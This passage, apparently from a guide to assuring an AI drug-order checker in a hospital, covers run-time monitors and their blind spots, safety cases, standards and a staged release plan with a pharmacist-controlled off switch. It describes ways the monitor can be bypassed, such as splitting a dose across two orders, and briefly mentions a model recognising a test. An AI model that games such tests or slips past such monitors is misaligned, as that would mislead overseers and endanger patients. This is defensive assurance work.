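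If this rule were all that mattered, the hospital could use the monitor without the model. The model is worth having only if it also catches problems in the doctor's notes that the rule doesn't cover. The monitor gives no protection when the model misses those problems.

| Situation (illustration) | Why the monitor doesn't help |
|---|---|
| The specification uses the laboratory's scaled kidney figure instead of actual clearance | It applies the same wrong rule |
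| A doctor splits 40 mg into two orders of 20 mg | Each order is within the limit, unless the monitor adds up all current orders |
| The record contains another patient's kidney value | The recorded values satisfy the rule |
| A new interacting drug is missing from the list | The lookup finds nothing |
| The model blocks a drug that the patient urgently needs | It checks only approvals |

The hospital can't multiply the failure rates of the model and the monitor to calculate how often both will fail, because a single wrong record can make both fail.

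#### The fallback needs testing too

A veto is useful only if the fallback is safe. The Waymo car in Austin stopped for the school bus and asked a person, but the person gave the wrong answer. In the illustration, if the monitor sends 50 of the 1,000 daily orders to pharmacists and each order takes them five minutes, they have about four hours of extra work. If the model fails completely, all 1,000 orders go to them, which is about 83 hours of work in one day. The hospital should rehearse such a day before release.

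Monitors can also check whether the assumptions behind the tests still hold. Ammann proposes tools that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment and report anything that doesn't fit. The hospital could count the high-dose orders for patients with weak kidneys. If these were 1 in 500 orders during the tests, the hospital should expect about 60 in 30 days. A count above 83 would be more than three standard deviations too high, which suggests that the mix of patients has changed.

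### The safety case and the standards

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It begins with a falsifiable claim, such as "on these four wards, the model and monitor together let through fewer overdoses than pharmacists do now". The writer divides this into smaller claims, gives the evidence for each, and explains why it is sufficient. A reviewer who doesn't report to the project's manager then looks for gaps in the argument.

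The claim should compare the component with current practice. Keeping an imperfect component off the wards may not be safe if the alternative is a tired doctor whose decisions nobody checks. But a system that is better on average may still make a new kind of error, so the case has to cover both average performance and new errors.

The standards below differ in how much they prescribe. None was written for a hospital's drug-order checker, but a hospital can borrow from them.

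| Standard | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (2011), aircraft software | Requirements that engineers can trace to code and tests, with stricter checks where failure is more serious. A supplement lets proof replace some tests | A measured failure rate, and how to trace requirements into a trained network |
| IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), electronic safety systems in general | One of four safety levels for each safety function. The strictest allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of continuous use | Proof that the software meets that rate, since for software it mainly prescribes methods |
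| UL 4600 (2020, third edition 2023), self-driving vehicles and similar products | A safety case, independent assessment, and measurements after release that show whether its claims still hold | A fixed number of test miles or a pass mark |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), AI in safety functions | Nothing binding, as it is a technical report that describes risks and suitable methods | The required level of evidence |
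| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI component, control of its training data, and an argument that it meets the requirements | Numerical limits for a particular product |

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at every safety level except the lowest, a warning that applies to learned components. ISO 21448, described earlier, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Committees revise all these documents, so the assessor should check which edition the regulator or contract names, and whether a newer one is due before release.

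Compliance means that the developer followed a demanding process or made a complete argument. When a target failure rate is too low to measure, such as one failure in 100 million hours, compliance may be the best evidence available, but it is not a measurement of the actual rate.

A safety case also has to be about the system that the hospital will use. Ammann notes that a regulator who receives a proof needs a reason to believe that it applies to that system. For a program on the hospital's own computers, the assessor can check that the installed file has the same digital fingerprint as the one the vendor tested or proved. The assessor can't do this for a model that runs on the vendor's computers, so the contract has to require notice of every change.

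### What each kind of evidence supports

An assessor can use the following table to check whether the evidence for each claim in the safety case is strong enough and whether anything has since invalidated it.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | What voids it |
|---|---|---|
| A failing test | This version has a fault | The expected result was wrong |
| Unit tests that pass | These cases work | The component changes, or the expected results were wrong |
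| Full coverage | The tests reached every item that the tester counted | The code changes |
| A property or metamorphic relation that holds on generated inputs | No violation appeared among the inputs that met the condition | Few or no inputs met the condition, or the relation is wrong |
| An attack that finds nothing | This attacker failed with this access and effort | A better attack appears, or the model recognised the test |
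| Random tests without a failure | The failure rate is below a stated limit, with stated confidence | The mix of inputs changes, the runs weren't independent, or the oracle missed errors |
| A test of every input | No input in the set fails | The component is random, or real inputs fall outside the set |
| A machine-checked proof | The property holds for every input in its scope | The statement is wrong, the running code differs from the model, or the trusted base has a fault |
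| A record of real use | This version failed at the observed rate under past conditions | An update, a new setting, or failures that nobody reported |
| A run-time monitor | No output that breaks the monitored rule takes effect | Wrong data reaches the monitor, or an output bypasses it |

Different kinds of evidence support each other only if they don't fail for the same reason. If tests, a proof and a monitor all use the laboratory's kidney figure, an error in that figure makes all three wrong.

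### Releasing the drug-order checker

Suppose the hospital's safety case for the model and monitor contains the following evidence, all of it invented for this illustration:

- Pharmacists who had not seen the code described 50 patients by age, height, weight and creatinine. The monitor's verdicts matched theirs, so it probably uses the right kidney formula.
- The monitor gave the right result in all 1,360,359 cases.
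- The model got 2,995 orders right, drawn at random from the four wards where it will work. This supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.
- The model blocked 459 overdoses drawn at random from past records. This supports a rate below 1 in 100 for overdoses of that kind, with 99% confidence.
- An outside team spent two weeks trying to get an overdose approved. It succeeded once, by splitting the dose between two orders. The monitor now adds up all current orders, and the hospital has repeated the tests.
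- For four weeks, the model gave verdicts that nobody acted on while pharmacists worked as usual. This showed that the connections to the live records work, but not how doctors will behave once they rely on the model.

This evidence could justify a limited release, but not unsupervised use across the hospital. The release would cover adult patients on the four tested wards whose kidney values are less than two days old, and only drugs that were on the list at the time of the tests. It would use one named version of the model with fixed settings. All other cases would go to a pharmacist.

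After release, pharmacists check 100 of the 1,000 daily verdicts, chosen at random. In 30 days they check 3,000, enough to renew the claim of 1 in 1,000 if they find no errors. They also review every veto, because a rise in vetoes means the model is getting worse or the orders have changed.

The hospital has to choose its limits before it sees the results. It might stop using the model if pharmacists find three wrong verdicts of any kind in 30 days. A good model that errs on 1 order in 10,000 would reach this limit in only about 0.4% of 30-day periods. A model that errs on 1 in 1,000 would reach it in 58% of periods, and one that errs on 1 in 300 would almost always reach it. Stopping after a single minor error would catch bad models sooner, but it would also stop the good model in about a quarter of periods.

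| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The model or monitor lets an overdose through | Withdraws both from automatic approval the same day and looks for similar orders since the release |
| Pharmacists find three wrong verdicts in 30 days | Returns to full pharmacist review until it has found the cause |
| The vendor changes the model, its instructions or its settings | Keeps the old version, or repeats the model's tests with new random orders |
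| The hospital changes a drug code, kidney formula or record system | Tests the connections and reruns the monitor's cases before the change goes live |
| More than 83 high-dose orders for patients with weak kidneys arrive in 30 days | Recalculates the failure rate for the new mix and tests more orders of this kind |
| A new drug comes into use | Sends orders for patients who take it to a pharmacist until someone has updated the list and tests |
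| Pharmacists can't keep up with the orders sent to them | Reduces the number of wards that use the model |

The senior pharmacist on duty should be able to switch the model off without asking the vendor or the manager who bought it. Before release, the hospital should try switching it off once on an ordinary weekday, with real staff and a full day's orders, and measure how long patients wait for their drugs.
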